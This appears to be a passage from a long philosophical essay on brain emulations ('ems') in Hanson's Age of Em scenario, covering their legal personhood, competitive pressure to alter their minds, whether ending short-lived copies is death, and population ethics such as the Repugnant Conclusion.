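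Employers could also easily replace an unhappy em instead of improving its job. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that an owner could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a newer version. An employer who mistreats human staff at least has to wait for replacements. Without a protected right to leave, an em that complained would have very little bargaining power.

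These rights would not help an em that nobody could find, so the law would have to allow inspectors into private computers. Bostrom and Shulman compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home. They propose a digital inspector that sees everything on a machine, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. Its code could be public so owners could check what it would report.

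Encryption could defeat such an inspector. A reader at Overcoming Bias pointed out that some methods let a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so an inspector with full access would see only gibberish. The reader added that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program does. These are serious objections, but a state could still require operators of large computers to show what they run, and treat a refusal as suspicious. Computing on encrypted data is also so slow at present that it would wipe out a slave owner's profit, though this would not stop a rich sadist with one captive.

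### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have begun to legislate in the opposite direction. In 2022, Idaho barred personhood for artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024, Utah forbade its public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, plants, bodies of water or the weather, among other things. The legislators were presumably thinking of chatbots and lawsuits on behalf of rivers, not copies of human brains.

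A court would have to decide whether "artificial intelligence" includes ems, because Idaho's sentence doesn't define the term. A lawyer for an em could argue that the em is a human being running on different hardware, and that nobody designed its intelligence. The opposing lawyer could quote Hanson, who describes ems as a form of artificial intelligence in his own summary of his book.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is less ambiguous. It would declare all AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or marrying. It defines AI broadly enough to include any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation, and an em would closely fit that definition. An em in Ohio could then not own its savings or the computer it ran on, and the scanned person's marriage would not carry over to it.

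Under such laws, an em could not sue in its own name, although torturing it would not become legal. If someone stole a copy, the company that held the file could sue for the loss of its software, but if the company itself mistreated the em, nobody might have the right to sue.

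## Would competition remove what makes life good?

Even an em with full legal rights would have to compete with ems that earned slightly more because someone had removed part of their minds. Hanson expects ems to stay recognisably human under this pressure. Scott Alexander, Bostrom and Shulman worry that competition would eventually eliminate love, art and perhaps consciousness. Hanson is probably right about the first ems with long careers, but his argument applies much less well to spurs, and it gets weaker as engineers learn to alter minds.

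### Selection for output

Somebody has to pay for each copy of an em, so a trait would spread if it made ems earn more for what they cost, much as a trait spreads among animals if it helps them leave more offspring. Suppose running an em costs 1 an hour and removing its interest in music makes it 2% more productive. Employers would copy the altered em until its wage fell to 1 an hour. An unaltered rival would then earn about 0.98, too little to pay for its hardware. A tweak that raised output by 2% would spread in the same way even if it filled the em with dread, and one that lowered output by 2% would die out even if it made the em's evenings blissful.

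Hanson argued in 1994 that copying would let human values evolve quickly again, and that investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay a loan. Since copies are exact, new variants would come from new scans, experience and tweaks. Hanson thought someone might try to alter an em's values with drug-like changes or even torture, restarting from the same point each time. But he suspected that people already differ enough to make such experiments unnecessary.

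Selection can quickly remove abilities that the environment has made unnecessary. *Technology will destroy human nature* gives the example of "Spiegelman's monster", a piece of viral RNA that shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. The biologist Sol Spiegelman had supplied the enzyme and raw materials for copying it, so it no longer needed its genes for infecting bacteria, and shorter strands were copied faster. An em's brain also has parts that its job doesn't need, and running them costs money. However, cutting parts out of a brain is much more likely to break something useful than cutting parts out of that RNA.

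Competition would give happiness no special protection. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that people worldwide rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. This might mean that moderate happiness is useful to minds like ours, though perhaps it was useful mainly because cheerful people seemed healthy and well liked, which made them popular with our ancestors. If so, we may be more cheerful than our work requires.

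Owners could set an em's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs, and would choose whichever mood was most profitable. Bostrom thinks this could be "joyful eagerness" or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, and that nobody knows which. The experiments with comedy clips and call-centre staff suggest it would be the cheerful mood. But they compared only ordinary good and bad moods, and engineers might be able to produce states no human has experienced.

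### Alexander's slide towards an empty economy

In his review at Slate Star Codex, Alexander places ems on a spectrum between present-day humans and an economy with nobody in it. The first ems have lost their biological bodies and the usual way of having children, but they still have leisure. Ems a little further along have no leisure, because an employer can get more work out of the same hardware without it. After that, employers start to change the ems themselves.

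Competition would probably remove sexual desire first. Hanson suggests in his book that ems may suppress it with tweaks similar to castration, perhaps with a switch that the em controls. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replies that he could already do this with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil, and he expects it to happen within about ten minutes of the start of the em era.

Competition would next remove wandering attention. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and bad for the body. An em has no body to harm. Engineers could apply the drug's effect only to the brain regions where it helps, and restore a damaged em from a backup. An employer would strengthen the effect if an em lawyer began to think about philosophy while drafting a contract.

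The most drastic tweak is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly. An em that controlled its own stimulation could enjoy itself whatever it was doing, so it would hardly need leisure. An employer who controlled the stimulation could make the em want to do whatever task it had been given. Alexander considers this more abject than slavery, since a slave can at least wish to be somewhere else.

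An em with all of these tweaks would never think about anything except its current task, and would never want to. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such ems and one with no people at all. He calls the latter the Ascended Economy, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Eventually it sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other companies like it. Such an economy could keep growing, and even spread into space, without benefiting anyone.

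The last step is the weakest. If ordinary ems are conscious, an em that concentrates very hard is presumably conscious too, just as an absorbed surgeon is. Alexander says he isn't sure what consciousness would mean for ems that do nothing interesting with it, but whether they felt delight or dread would matter a great deal to them.

He also retreated somewhat in a follow-up post, *Ascended Economy*. He argues that the first companies have to sell to humans, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer. A steel company and a mining-robot company might end up trading only with each other, but he thinks this would happen only by accident. He doesn't expect such a future anyway, because he thinks superintelligent AI would arrive before anyone could build an economy around it. Human customers would give the economy a purpose, but employers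 in the middle of the chain would still have the same reasons to alter their ems.

### Are love and daydreaming part of the job?

Hanson used Alexander as a counterexample in *Alexander on Age of Em*. Alexander had a demanding full-time job and also wrote long, careful essays on many subjects. Hanson thinks an em economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is", and doubts that he would get more done if drugs made him forget sex and stop daydreaming. Breaks make people more productive, apparently not just by keeping them motivated. A wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss. People who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and understand office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships.

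Hanson also argues that these traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so adapting them to new uses would usually make more sense than discarding them. According to the book's summary, the brain's complexity makes ems unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. Hanson thinks a weaker inclination towards art, sex or parenting is more likely. He expects the features that support social life, and those we share with other mammals, to last longest.

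This is a good answer for jobs like Alexander's, but it gives employers a reason to preserve love and daydreaming only as long as they are useful. If an employer found a tweak that made colleagues trust each other without the risk of heartbreak, the economic case for love would disappear. A weaker inclination towards art could also be a serious loss, even if the em could still paint when asked.

Hanson's reply is much weaker for spurs, which he expects to do most of the work. The benefits of friendship and daydreaming take days or years to appear, and a spur ends long before that. An employer could therefore let one em daydream until it had a good idea, then make 1,000 spurs to carry it out and suppress their distracting thoughts. The original would keep its marriage and its love of music, but spurs that could think of neither would work about 99.9% of the hours.

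It isn't clear how bad this would be. A human surgeon doesn't think about music during an operation either, and people don't pity her for it, but unlike the spur, she has a life to return to afterwards.

### Outsourcing the mind

Competition could also cause ems to lose mental abilities that nobody deliberately removed. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines uploads that gradually hire specialised programs to do what they once did for themselves. An em doesn't need to be good at arithmetic if it can buy the answers from a program that is better at it. The same could later be true of planning, or of judging other people. Each purchase makes sense, but the result might be a very complex economy in which nothing is conscious. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander quotes Bostrom's later description of such a society as "a Disneyland with no children."

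Outsourcing avoids Hanson's point about complexity, because nobody has to understand a part of the brain to stop using it.

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay whole and conscious but stop doing most of what makes life enjoyable. Humans joke, dance and make art partly to show off, and these displays work because they are hard to fake. Ems might have easier ways to prove their abilities, such as letting a trusted auditor test them. Hanson's forecast gives this some support, since he expects ems to show off less than we do because they are poorer and know each other better. Still, many people sing when nobody is listening, so ems would probably keep at least some of this enjoyment even if they had no one to impress.

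### Copies that put the group first

Selection would also act on how much ems value their own survival. Shulman thinks it would favour "superorganisms", his term for self-sacrificing groups of copies. Their members would let the group restart and delete them as its work required, which he thinks might multiply their productivity severalfold. The group could also experiment on its members' minds, although he expects most of these experiments to leave the em impaired or mentally ill. Ems that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape the experiments, so groups of loyal ems would improve faster.

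The group could keep its members' loyalty very stable by testing them in staged situations, copying only those that passed, and ending each copy before experience changed its values. Shulman worries that if a small advantage is enough to outbid everyone else for hardware, competition could force these groups to change their members in ways that raise output, even if the changes also raise the risk of insanity. He thinks the eventual population might seem worthless to earlier humans and ems.

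Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts could provide most of the same gains. An em could agree before copying what resources the copy would get and when it would end. Copies that always restart from a single version also cannot easily combine what they learn in different jobs, so a group run like this would innovate less. Genes and culture have long pushed humans towards team loyalty, and Hanson suspects that pushing further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

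Hanson is probably right that extreme loyalty would make ems worse at some jobs. But contracts are least reliable in the risky experiments that Shulman has in mind. An em might agree to a tweak, and to deletion if it failed, then wake up changed and want to live. Somebody would have to force it to keep its promise, whereas a loyal em would keep it willingly. So some selection for ems that don't mind being deleted seems very likely, as Hanson accepts.

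Shulman thinks the same loyalty might eventually allow ems to stop this competition. Police made from copies of a few carefully tested ems could enforce a worldwide limit on mind experiments, with members of rival groups watching each other. Such police could equally well enforce a permanent tyranny, so he recommends choosing and training the first ems very carefully.

### How long would human minds keep paying?

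Hanson and Alexander disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly describing different times. Hanson's reply to Alexander is about the early em era. He says he isn't offering "any long term assurances", and in 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once people could modify brains substantially. A valued capacity is safe from competition as long as removing it would lose more in output than it saved in expenses, and nobody had found a cheaper substitute. The important question is how long those conditions would hold.

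A commenter on Hanson's reply explains why it might not last long. If a modified em did the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies could take over a whole industry. Researchers who licensed the change for 5% of the copies' wages would make a fortune, so many people would look for such changes. The research could also be fast, since a 30-day trial on 1,000 copies of a kilo-em would take 43 minutes of clock time. If the em era lasted two years of clock time, kilo-em researchers would have 2,000 subjective years to work, whereas psychiatrists have had modern drugs for less than a century.

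However, trial and error tends to find small improvements to an existing design. It is much harder to build a mind that keeps a lawyer's judgment but has no private life. Anyone who understood judgment well enough to do that could probably build an AI lawyer from scratch, and would have little reason to start with a human. Bostrom also thinks unconscious workers are most likely with AI built from scratch. So the far end of Alexander's spectrum would probably come about because AI took the ems' jobs, not because employers gradually removed parts of the ems' minds.

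Controlling the reward system is different because it requires very little understanding of how the brain works. Alexander points out that surgeons can already do it. The main obstacle is that an employer can reward only what it can observe. The galley boss who can't tell which rowers are slacking doesn't know whom to reward, just as he doesn't know whom to whip. An em that got a burst of joy for each finished contract would soon want to finish contracts, whether or not the work was any good. This would limit the use of reward switches in complicated jobs, but they could work very well in simple, easily measured ones.

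### Ems made to want only their work

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society that makes people to fit their jobs. The state treats embryos and trains children so that each class will enjoy its work. For example, it keeps future rocket engineers upside down for part of their time as embryos, so that as adults they will be happiest repairing rockets in that position. An official explains that the secret of happiness is "liking what you've got to do". Most readers are horrified by this society even though almost everybody in it is content.

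Alexander says that Hanson's world, like Huxley's, has little crime and plenty of food, and that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds if everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day. He still objects, because he would make great sacrifices to defend his values, even though he admits they may be provincial and arbitrary. This is a good reason for him to oppose such a future, but it doesn't show that the ems would be worse off.

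Philosophers have studied a similar problem in humans, called adaptive preferences. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to poverty. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks for decades for less than men earned and saw no point in complaining. If we judged her life only by whether she was satisfied, we would miss an injustice. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) suggests that we should suspect a preference if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up in better ones.

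An em that lost interest in music because it never had a free evening would fit this description, since its interest might return after a few months of evenings off. But if a tweak removed the interest, free evenings would not bring it back. The em's preference would then pass Khader's last test, even though an engineer changed its wishes more than poverty changed Jayamma's. The test works for people because some of their old wishes usually survive, but a good enough tweak would leave none.

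Ems offer another test, because engineers could reverse the tweak and ask the em again. If the em preferred the working life both with and without the tweak, that would be strong evidence that the life suited it. More likely, it would prefer whichever state it was in at the time, and its answers wouldn't show which life suited it better.

It also matters whether anyone changed the em. If employers copy someone like Jiro Ono, who already wanted to work all day, nobody has taken anything from him. One can still regret a world full of such people, but not as a loss to them. Tweaking an em does take something from its earlier version. That version may have agreed to the change, as people agree to treatment for a phobia, but an em that must accept a tweak or lose its job isn't choosing very freely.

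A hedonist would say that an em tweaked to feel delighted all day has one of the best lives anyone has ever had, even if its employer controls the delight. But if anxiety makes an em work harder, its employer might make it anxious instead, and then a hedonist may think its life is one of the worst.

Someone who counts only present desires has to approve of even the reward switch, which works much like Parfit's craving drug. Parfit asked instead what someone wants for her life as a whole, and few people would choose a life of cravings designed by their employer. An informed-desire theorist would ask what the em would want if it understood all its options. The answer depends on whether we imagine the em with or without the tweak, and it isn't clear from the theory which we should imagine.

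An objective list theorist would still count the lost friendship and autonomy against the em's life. On the hybrid view, friends would no longer do this em any good, because it couldn't enjoy them. Someone harmed it by removing its ability to benefit from them.

Perfectionists judge a life by how well it fulfills the nature of the being who lives it. Enough tweaks might turn an em into a new kind of being, and its narrow life could then be an excellent example of that kind. This would be odd, because engineers could then turn a bad life into a good one just by removing more of the person.

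Bostrom adds that even if all workers were constantly pleased, the outcome might still be deeply objectionable on other moral grounds. He recommends ensuring that someone could intervene if things went badly. If ems were tweaked, this would mean keeping an unaltered backup of each one, because otherwise nobody could be sure of restoring what a tweak had removed.

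## Is ending a short-lived copy a death?

An engineer who restores an em from a backup ends the version that was running. Such endings would be routine in Hanson's forecast, where most ems are spurs, temporary copies that end after a short task. If each ending is a death, most em lives are cut off within hours, but if it is more like a lapse of memory, very few ems die young. The answer seems to depend on how long the copy has lived apart from its source. Ending a spur after an hour looks more like amnesia than death, while ending a copy that has had a year of its own looks much more like death. Even an ending that isn't quite a death could deprive the spur of a future it wanted, or frighten it while it waits.

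### The forgotten party

As early as 1994, Hanson wrote in an essay in Extropy that some people would refuse to make a copy that would probably run out of money and have to be "evicted" from its brain. Others would think eviction not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences since the copying.

He returned to the idea in a 2016 essay, *Is Forgotten Party Death?* A reply at the blog Nintil (2016) reconstructs his argument as a series of cases, roughly as follows:

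1. You go to a party, and drink or a pill makes you forget it.
2. The same thing happens, but the party is far away.
3. An em goes into storage while a spur works somewhere else. The spur ends and the em wakes up.
4. The em stays awake while the spur works, and then the spur ends.

Hardly anyone thinks that someone dies in case 1. If each case is no worse than the one before it, nobody dies in case 4 either.

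Nintil rejects the step from case 2 to case 3. In case 2, one person goes away and comes home, while in case 3 there are two ems and one never wakes up. The post argues that having one lasting brain makes a person separate from any copies, whose consciousness the person doesn't share.

A reader at Overcoming Bias objects to case 1 because a drunk person's brain on Sunday morning still develops out of its state on Saturday night, even if some memories are missing. To match what happens with a spur, a drug would have to return the whole brain to its state before the party. Someone who was halfway through a sentence when the drug took effect would finish that sentence a second time when it wore off. Such a drug would need to keep a complete copy of the earlier brain inside the skull, so the party would just be another spur case.

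These are good objections to the comparison with drink, but ems provide a better comparison. Suppose a fire destroys an em's hardware and its clan restarts it from a backup made five minutes earlier. Few ems would hold a funeral, even though a mind has stopped and an earlier version has carried on without its last five minutes. If that isn't a death, it is hard to see why losing an hour would be. But the same reasoning could extend to a year or fifty years, so it seems more sensible to say that the loss grows gradually with the amount of time lost.

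### What would have to survive?

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several theories of what has to continue for a person to survive. Chalmers applies them to moving a human mind onto a computer, but they are also relevant to spurs.

Biological theories of identity require a living brain or organism. On a strict reading, the scanned human doesn't survive as an em, and it is unclear what would make two ems the same individual. An em's nearest equivalent to a body is its hardware. If identity depends on hardware, a spur running on its own machine is a separate individual from the start. But an em would then also die whenever it moved to a faster computer, which few ems would accept.

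Psychological theories require continuity of memory and other mental states, with each state causing the next. After an em makes a spur, both the spur and the original easily count as continuations of the em that existed before the copying. In an example from Chalmers, a nondestructive scan of Dave's brain leaves both a BioDave and a DigiDave. They can't both be identical to Dave, because they are not identical to each other.

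One solution is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. BioDave is then Dave, and DigiDave would be Dave only if BioDave were gone. By the same rule, the original em normally counts as the survivor, and the spur would count only if the original were lost. Some philosophers object that this makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else.

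Derek Parfit's solution, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), was that psychological continuity matters rather than identity, and Dave has that continuity with both successors. Parfit also discussed a case very like a spur's, in which a machine makes a replica of him on Mars but damages his heart, leaving him only a few days to live on Earth. He argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica will carry on his life. He noted that people who take some real sleeping pills are briefly in a similar position, because the pills erase their memory of the last half-hour before they fell asleep.

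Opponents of Hanson's view can point to an asymmetry between an em and its spur. Chalmers thinks an unbroken stream of consciousness is a very strong reason to say that a person survives, so he finds it very plausible that Dave would survive the gradual replacement of his brain with silicon. A stream of consciousness could likewise run from the original em into its spur, which gives the original good reason to expect to become the spur. But no stream runs from the spur's last thought back to the original, so the spur has no such reason to expect to become the original. Hanson therefore needs Parfit's stronger claim that having someone almost exactly like you carry on is nearly as good as surviving yourself.

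Alternatively, a person may be more like a book than like a single printed copy. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading loses the particular individual, or "token", but saves the "type". Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. If so, ending a spur need not destroy the person, just as burning one copy doesn't destroy the book. But a spur forms memories that no other copy has. Ending it after an hour destroys only a few of these, whereas ending it after a year may destroy the only instance of a changed version of the person.

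The table applies these views to a spur whose original is still running.

| What has to continue | One hour apart | One day apart | One year apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware, in place of a body | An individual ends | An individual ends | An individual ends |
| The closest successor | The em survives as the original | The em survives as the original | The em survives as the original, but the copy has had a life of its own |
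| Psychological continuity, as Parfit saw it | Very little is lost | A day's experience is lost | New friendships, skills and plans are lost |
| The type | It survives | It survives | The copy may have become a different type |

For an em aged 50, an hour is about 0.0002% of its life and a year is about 2%. These percentages understate how much can change in a year. In that time, the copy may have married or come to dislike its original. Its friends could not simply replace it with the original, which has never met them and has spent the year building a life elsewhere.

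Philosophers are divided about such cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. They would probably be less inclined to say that a spur survives, because the traveller's last thoughts, unlike a spur's, continue at the destination.

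Another 12% thought identity is a further fact, beyond a person's psychology and physical make-up. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues, following Parfit, that personal survival matters only if a view like this is correct. If identity is just a pattern, it matters less whether the spur "really" dies, and it is more useful to ask what it loses.

### What the spur loses, and what it fears

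Many philosophers think death is bad mainly because it deprives people of good lives they would otherwise have had. If a spur would have enjoyed another fifty subjective years, ending it deprives it of those years, whether it has lived for an hour or a year. The original's fifty years make up for this only if the original's future counts as the spur's own. Anyone who rejects Parfit's view should therefore be very worried about hour-long spurs, since there would be billions of them.

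How much a spur loses when it ends depends on what would have happened otherwise. Few spurs could afford fifty years at full speed, so the realistic alternative might be retirement at a slower speed. If employers had to keep every spur running, they would make far fewer. A spur may be glad to have had a good hour rather than no life at all and still want to continue.

The loss may include more than missed pleasures. Hofweber (2026) argues in *Ignorance and the Harm of Death* that a significant part of the harm of death is connected to ignorance. A lawyer's spur that spends its only afternoon on a contract will never know whether the deal went through, or what became of its husband. The original will find out about the husband, but that helps the spur only if the original's knowledge is in some sense the spur's too.

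Whether the spur suffers from knowing that it will end depends on its psychology. A spur can lose a great deal even if it is calm. If its employer stopped it in mid-sentence without warning, it would feel no fear but would lose the same future. A spur might also spend its last hour in dread even if Parfit is right that it has little to fear.

Hanson may well be right that ems would take these endings calmly after short tasks, which leave little time to brood. But two readers at Overcoming Bias have doubts. One points out that demanding work needs a whole mind, which will also think about its own place in the world. When its time is up, it must choose whether to go on, and the reader can't see why any em would choose to stop. The other suspects that em society might make it shameful for a copy to want a life of its own, and that some copies would rebel, like someone in feudal Japan who refused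 ritual suicide. If wanting to live were shameful, frightened spurs would have a reason to hide their fear, so we should be wary of assuming that spurs who seem calm really are.

If engineers could merge a spur's experiences back into the original, much less would be lost. But merging two minds would take a far better understanding of the brain than copying one does, and Hanson's main scenario assumes that ems lack that understanding.

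### A thousand working days for every holiday

Scott Alexander, writing at Slate Star Codex, describes a more extreme version of the life of Hanson's plumber. An em spends every day on holiday, and each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies of it, works them for a day, and then ends them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, so it arrives cheerful and ready to work.

After a year, the em remembers 365 holidays, but its copies have lived through 365,000 working days that nobody remembers. Of every 1,001 days lived, 1,000 are working days.

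The scores below show how much this matters, with a holiday at 10 and a day that is neither good nor bad at 0. They leave out any harm from the endings themselves.

| A working day | Total for the 1,001 days | Average per day lived | Average per day the em remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant (2) | 2,010 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Neutral (0) | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Slightly unpleasant (−1) | −990 | −1.0 | 10 |

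The average score of the remembered days is 10, however good or bad the work is. But the holiday barely affects the average across all days lived, which is negative if each working day scores below −0.01.

When asking whether it was good to make a copy, we should count only the day of work that the copy adds. A defender of the scheme could say that we should instead judge each copy's life as a whole. After ten years, every new copy can look back on about 3,650 holidays and will have only one working day, so even a dreadful day is a small part of a wonderful life. This is true of each copy, but the 1,000 copies share a single past. Adding up their lives would give 3.65 million holidays, when only 3,650 took place.

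The memories still matter if they make the work more pleasant. A copy that feels rested and grateful might score its day at 2 instead of −1, and counting by days lived already includes that improvement. Someone who cares about the shape of a whole life could also give the copy some credit for ending with so much happiness behind it, but not enough to make up for much misery at work.

The scheme also misleads the em about its chances. Every morning it remembers always having got the holiday, so it might expect another. But 1,001 ems wake up with those same memories, and 1,000 of them go to work. An em that understood this would go to bed thinking it had a 99.9% chance of working the next day and then ending.

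### Who would agree to be copied?

Alexander thinks that whether ending a copy is really a death is almost irrelevant to the forecast, because at least some ems will think it isn't, and they will be the ones who volunteer. Nintil, which rejects Hanson's argument, accepts this prediction and adds that if Hanson were the only person who held his view, the em world would fill up with copies of him.

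This is a good argument about what ems would come to believe, but it isn't evidence that they would be right, because clans that were relaxed about ending copies would multiply just as fast even if every ending were a death.

An em that is very willing to be copied could still have very frightened spurs. Some people would agree because they didn't care what happened to a copy. Imagine an em that thinks "the copy won't be me" and expects to stay at home while someone else does the work. Its spur wakes up with the same belief and concludes that the em at home is someone else and that its own life is about to end. To find out whether spurs are frightened, an employer would have to ask them and not just the original.

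Other ems might believe that being ended is death and accept it anyway. A reader at Overcoming Bias compares them to honeybees and ants, which sacrifice themselves for their colonies. Selection could favour this willingness to die just as easily as the belief that nobody dies. Either way, employers would get many of the productivity gains that Shulman expects from self-sacrificing ems.

A ruthless employer might prefer ems that dread deletion, as a reader of Hanson's post about Jiro argued, but fear helps the employer only if good work can delay deletion. A spur that will be deleted at five o'clock whatever it does has no reason to hurry, and might spend the afternoon trying to escape. The employer could instead promise to keep the best spur out of every hundred. Keeping one would cost little, and the other 99 might end in terror. This seems a real danger for tasks that are easy to score.

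Even a well-chosen em could produce a spur that changes its mind. Suppose an em agrees at nine to make a spur that will end at noon, and by eleven the spur wants to live. If the spur is the same person as the em, it made the agreement itself, but we normally let people withdraw from a medical trial, especially when their life is at stake. If the spur is a different person, it never agreed to anything. In either case, the agreement doesn't seem enough to justify ending the spur by force.

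An employer could reply that the spur exists only because of the promise, and that nobody would make spurs if spurs could break it. That may be true, but children exist only because of their parents, and we don't let parents set the date of a child's death as a condition of having the child. The reply also gets weaker the longer the copy lives. An hour-old spur has almost the same mind as the em that signed, so spurs that young would probably rarely change their minds. After a year, the copy may have reasons to live that the em never had when it signed.

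Employers could store such a spur instead of deleting it. This would cost little and leave the decision open, but it saves the spur only if somebody eventually runs it again. Employers could also check the em's consent before relying on it, by making a few hundred trial spurs and offering each a free choice between ending and a paid retirement. If nearly all of them chose to end, the em probably knew what its spurs would want when it signed. If a tenth of them chose retirement, about 100 of every 1,000 later spurs would probably want it too.

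## Would an em world be a good future?

An em world could be far better than a future without ems if their lives were clearly worth living. But any mistake about their welfare could affect billions of ems, and biological humans would live at the mercy of minds much faster than their own. In his book, Hanson observes that people usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral the inhabitants seem, and he thinks ems would do well by this standard. He thinks they would also do well by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living. This measure ignores how good each life is, and philosophers have struggled to find an acceptable way to weigh the number of lives against their quality.

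### Ratings from 0 to 10

On Econlib in June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson to rate the present Earth and the age of em on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson gave the Earth a 2 and the age of em a 5, or 4.9 if humans went extinct within a year.

Hanson assumed that Caplan wanted the total value of the entire future, so the numbers don't compare daily life now with daily life as an em. He therefore took the first option to mean that humans carry on without ems or any other AI until they die out naturally. The em era scores 5 because it would give civilisation a decent chance of continuing further, although the era itself might last only a year or two.

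In Econlib's *Robin's answers to my three questions* (2016), a horrified Caplan wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even infinitely many ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm", because the total value of the future is huge.

That is true, but the ratings also imply that a slightly better chance of reaching the em era could outweigh the loss of humanity. Reaching the em era adds 3 points, and losing every biological human subtracts 0.1. If we can average such ratings over uncertain outcomes, Hanson should prefer a 94% chance of an em era that wipes out humanity to a 90% chance of one that spares it. Few people would agree, and Hanson might not either. He gave the numbers in a blog comment and stressed that he was an expert on facts, not values.

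The 4.9 also depends on ems being conscious. If they feel nothing, human extinction would leave almost nobody for whom the future could go well, and that future should score below the 2. Hanson replied that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think moral value requires atoms with exactly eight protons, meaning oxygen. But someone can believe that ems matter as much as humans and still be horrified at the killing of eight billion people.

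### More ems or richer ems?

In the earlier wage example, unlimited copying produced 1,600 million ems earning 1 an hour, while a minimum wage of 4 limited the number to 100 million. To compare these populations, suppose each better-paid em has a lifetime welfare of 10, where 0 is a life neither worth living nor worse than nothing.

Greaves's *Population axiology* gives formulas for the main views. A population of N people with average welfare w has a value of N × w on the total view and w on the average view. On a critical-level view, its value is N × (w − c), so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some level c above zero. The table sets c at 3 and counts value in millions. The smaller population scores 1,000 on the total view and 700 on the critical-level view.

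| Welfare of each subsistence em | Larger population, total view | Larger population, critical-level view | Which population is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 12,000 | 7,200 | The larger on both of these views, the smaller on the average view |
| 2 | 3,200 | −1,600 | The larger on the total view, the smaller on the other two |
| 0.5 | 800 | −4,000 | The smaller on all three |
| −0.1 | −160 | −4,960 | The smaller on all three |

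On the total view, the larger population is better if a subsistence life is worth more than 0.625, which is a sixteenth of the value of a better-paid life. On the critical-level view, a subsistence life has to be worth more than about 3.4. On the average view, the smaller population is better unless poorer ems are happier.

The top row may be the most realistic if low pay hurts ems as little as the American income data suggest. But an em that earned 4 an hour might also use the money to work shorter hours or leave a bad employer, which could matter more than the income itself.

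The bottom row is the worrying one because a survey could easily fail to distinguish a welfare of 0.1 from −0.1, and on the total view this difference decides whether the larger population is better than no ems at all. Doubling the number of ems at −0.1 would double the harm on the total view but make no difference on the average view, since a thousand such ems and a trillion have the same average.

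All of these figures depend on counting each em as one life, which is questionable when most ems are spurs. If an hour-long spur is a separate person, its lifetime welfare is tiny even if the hour is blissful, so on a critical-level view creating it makes the world worse. If the spur is an episode in its original's life, that blissful hour makes the world better. On the total view, the hour has the same value either way, because that view adds up all the good and bad hours regardless of whose they are.

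### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population, however good the lives in the smaller one are. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and found it very hard to accept. For example, 100 million ems with a welfare of 10 each have a total welfare of 1 billion. More than 100 billion ems at 0.01 each would have a larger total, so on the total view they would be the better population.

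Ems on subsistence wages would not necessarily have lives barely worth living, because subsistence describes their income, not their welfare. Hanson expects copying to stop when another em could not pay for its hardware, and in that case ems might still enjoy their lives a great deal. If copying instead stopped because no capable em thought another copy worth making, the last copies would have lives of close to zero value by their own estimate.

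Lives can also be barely worth living in different ways. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, describes a world whose inhabitants live only as long as some flowers bloom. He finds this world much less repugnant because it would still contain some of the best things in life. A world of happy spurs would resemble it. In his "Roller-Coaster" world, people have long lives in which wonderful things barely outweigh terrible ones. In his "Drab" world, nothing is bad but the only pleasures are something like muzak and potatoes, and he suggests imagining inhabitants with minds much simpler than ours. Ems would have human minds, so they would resemble these inhabitants only if engineers removed a great deal from their minds.

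Rejecting the total view isn't enough to escape the conclusion. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument that doesn't assume it. With the numbers used here, it goes like this:

1. Start with 100 million ems at 10.
2. Add 1,500 million others at 1, without affecting the first group. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the newcomers have lives worth living and harm nobody.
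3. Now suppose that everyone has 2 instead. Total and average welfare both rise and the inequality disappears, so this seems better.
4. The result is 1,600 million ems at 2, which therefore seems better than the original 100 million at 10.

Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

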